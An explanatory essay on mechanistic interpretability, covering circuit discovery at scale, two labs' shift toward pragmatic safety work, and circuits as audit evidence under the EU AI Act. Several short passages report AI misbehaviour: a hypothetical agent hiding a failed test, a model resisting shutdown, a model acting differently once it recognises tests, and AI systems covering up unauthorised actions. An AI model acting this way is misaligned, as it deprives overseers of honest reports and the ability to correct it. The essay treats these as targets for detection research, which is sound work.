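Researchers usually check the accuracy of fast scores against exact patching. *RelP* (2025) makes this comparison on eight models, the largest with seven billion parameters. In a larger model, researchers can still patch a sample of components, but not all the edges.

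*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution patching to pick a promising subgraph, then runs Edge Pruning inside it. This method was 46% faster than the baselines, and its circuits were equally faithful. On IOI, it kept the S-inhibition heads, which attribution patching alone discards when the circuit has to be very small. The speedup is modest compared with the growth in the number of edges as models get larger.

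### Locating and explaining in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. It was the first circuit study of a model this size and is still one of the most informative. They needed a large model because smaller ones can't do the task. When the answer had to be a letter from A to D, Chinchilla scored 68%, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

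"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" avoids testing all 5,200 of Chinchilla's components individually. The logits are a sum of the components' contributions, so one run per prompt gives every component's direct contribution to the correct letter's logit. When these contributions were averaged over 128 prompts, just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Only these 45 needed exact patching, and patching them all together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

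Direct contributions show only the end of a circuit, and even there they can mislead. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the two components with the largest direct contributions, the effects were much smaller than those contributions suggested. They suspect that later parts of the model weaken overconfident scores, but did not investigate this. Head 18 of layer 24, by contrast, had a mostly indirect effect, because it carries information from the text of the right answer to the final token, where other heads use it.

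Those other heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. To explain how such a head selects the letter, Lieberum and colleagues compressed its queries, keys and values to three dimensions each, without losing performance on ordinary questions. The compressed queries and keys seemed to encode "the Nth item in a list", so the head would attend to the third label if the third answer was right. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the head did.

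Lieberum and colleagues located a set of components that nearly determines the model's output, and partly explained one type of attention head in that set. They set aside what most people would want to know about a model answering exam questions, which is how it identifies the true answer.

### The record since 2023

Later studies of large models show the same gap between locating parts and explaining them:

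| Model | What researchers located | What they explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters (2023) | 45 heads and MLP blocks | Part of how one kind of head works |
| CodeLlama-13B (2024) | About 1,500 edges for each kind of prompt | One pair of heads |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed (2025) | A graph of learned features for each prompt | About a quarter of the prompts tried |
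| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | Small subcircuits around single neurons | Most neurons' roles, one neuron at a time |

AI agents did much of the explaining in the work on Qwen, unlike in the older studies. Tigges and colleagues tested the agents' descriptions by using them to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would be unlikely to pass this test. If agents can do this reliably, human reading time would no longer limit how many components a study can cover. However, describing neurons one at a time is still far from explaining the algorithm that hundreds of them carry out together.

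### Behaviour that runs over many tokens

A standard circuit search explains one next-token prediction. A model that debugs a program makes thousands of these predictions, and each token it produces becomes part of its next input. If patching an activation changes the third token, the text after it may change too, and then the patched and original runs no longer have matching positions to compare. Choosing a token is also a discrete step, so an ordinary gradient can't pass through it.

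*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* divides a written chain of reasoning into steps, such as choosing a premise, and looks for a separate circuit for each. For each step, an algorithm generates pairs of prompts that have the same format and length but differ in a fact or rule, so that the model outputs a different token at that point. This is possible because the problems are artificial, so the researchers know which fact each step depends on.

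Suppose instead that a coding agent hides a failed test from its user after 200 steps. Nothing in the history corresponds to the second "John", so there is no obvious word to change. Researchers could search for the smallest edit to the prompt that stops the behaviour, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did for a model that resisted being shut down. Such an edit would supply the missing prompt pair, but by the time researchers find it, they may already have most of the explanation they wanted.

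### Two laboratories change course

The Google DeepMind team has largely stopped working on circuits. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would work on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The signatories include Conmy, who co-developed ACDC, and two researchers who co-wrote the Chinchilla study, so the decision came partly from people who had done circuit analysis themselves.

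They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own, and list several obstacles:

- Self-repair prevents interventions from giving clean information.
- Learned features leave an approximation error that shows no sign of going away.
- Sampling, long conversations and the use of tools make the algorithm much more complex.
- Models built to be interpretable look too expensive to compete with frontier models.

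Their main example of the alternative comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in the company's tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, misalignment appeared at a rate of about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This is good evidence that partial understanding can be enough when researchers already know which concept they want to suppress, but weaker evidence that it can be enough to find a problem nobody suspects.

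Nanda and colleagues think reverse-engineering should continue as "one bet among several", judged by its results on practical tasks. They keep habits from circuit work, such as testing a mechanistic claim by predicting what an intervention will do, but they first try prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. Nanda was blunter about the original goal in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda called the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

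Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had mainly focused on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's first reason is that the need is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write out may catch fewer problems. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators then have to work out what the model was "thinking", often under time pressure. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not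 put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

The team still does basic science at several levels of abstraction, and it still uses some of the mathematics of circuit discovery. One of its newer tools, the Jacobian lens, averages gradients over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which is used to read out the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind RelP. This version reveals intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but it does not show which components computed them.

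Another tool turns activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic gave it to AI agents that were auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and they found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively than agents without it. These tools suit an investigator who needs an answer quickly. They provide weaker evidence about mechanism, because a concept they find in the activations may not have influenced the behaviour.

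The two changes of priority show where experienced researchers expect the next useful result, but they don't show that the older aim is impossible. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that planning for impact steers people away from scientific breakthroughs, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the concern that if methods that look inside a model have to beat easier methods on a task score, only those that raise the score will survive, whether or not they produce any understanding.

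### The case for continuing

The most optimistic researchers think the field overestimated how tangled networks are. Cammarata believes that most neurons are legible, so researchers can study a network directly and use AI agents to run experiments on it at scale. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, though the details will come in a companion paper. OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, where Cammarata works. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in this research.

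Shone and Dunlap found that moving neurons' outputs to other layers left their meaning roughly the same across most of the network. If this holds in larger models, researchers won't need a new vocabulary for every layer, which matters more as models get deeper.

Legible neurons would remove one of the DeepMind team's obstacles, the approximation error of learned features. Researchers would still have to deal with self-repair and find a corrupted prompt for a 200-step task. Because so many neurons matter on each token, the optimistic case also depends on agents being able to combine descriptions as well as write them. That case is strong enough to keep some people working on circuits, but it does not yet justify expecting a readable account of a frontier model.

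### Circuits as evidence in an audit

Companies have an incentive to offer such accounts prematurely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI's opacity keeps it out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses. An Anthropic information sheet presents interpretability as a future source of audit trails for regulated industries.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act, as Mahale quotes it, requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Article 86(1) gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these passages mentions circuits, so a provider could meet these requirements without circuit analysis.

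Mahale proposes a minimum standard for a provider that does file a circuit. Let $\pi^*$ be the share of defensible analyses that lead to the most common statement, and $\alpha$ the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. The evidence is fit to file only if

$$\pi^* \ge 1-\alpha .$$

A tolerance of 0.2 requires 80% agreement, but agreement on IOI was 41%. Even the simplest statement for an affected person, which has only two possible versions, reached only 73%.

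A regulator might respond by standardising the procedure, but could easily standardise the wrong part. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, while the metric had the largest effect on the statements. Standardising the ablation would therefore have made the circuits look more alike but left most of the disagreement between filings. Standardising every setting would produce perfect agreement, even if the prescribed procedure gave the wrong answer.

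Agreement is therefore necessary but not enough. The account would also have to cover the deployed model and the kinds of input it receives, and predict the model's behaviour on cases the analyst had not seen. Mahale's results for GPT-2 small don't show whether circuits in a large commercial system would do better or worse, but because of them the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to file a circuit as evidence.

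The two provisions also call for different kinds of circuit. Explaining "general logic" requires a mechanism that holds across inputs, and circuits often do worse in transfer tests. A person who was refused a loan needs an explanation of one decision, and an attribution graph is better suited to that. Researchers can choose which of their graphs to publish, but any applicant might ask a lender for an explanation. A method that gives satisfying insight for a quarter of prompts would leave most of the applicants who ask without an explanation.

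Claims that a model does *not* use a piece of information are the hardest to support. Suppose a lender submits a circuit that recovers 80% of the model's preference for refusing a loan, and the circuit contains no path from the applicant's postcode. The postcode could still affect the decision through components outside the circuit. Changing the postcode and running the model again tests this directly, without a circuit, but only for the applications and changes that someone tries.
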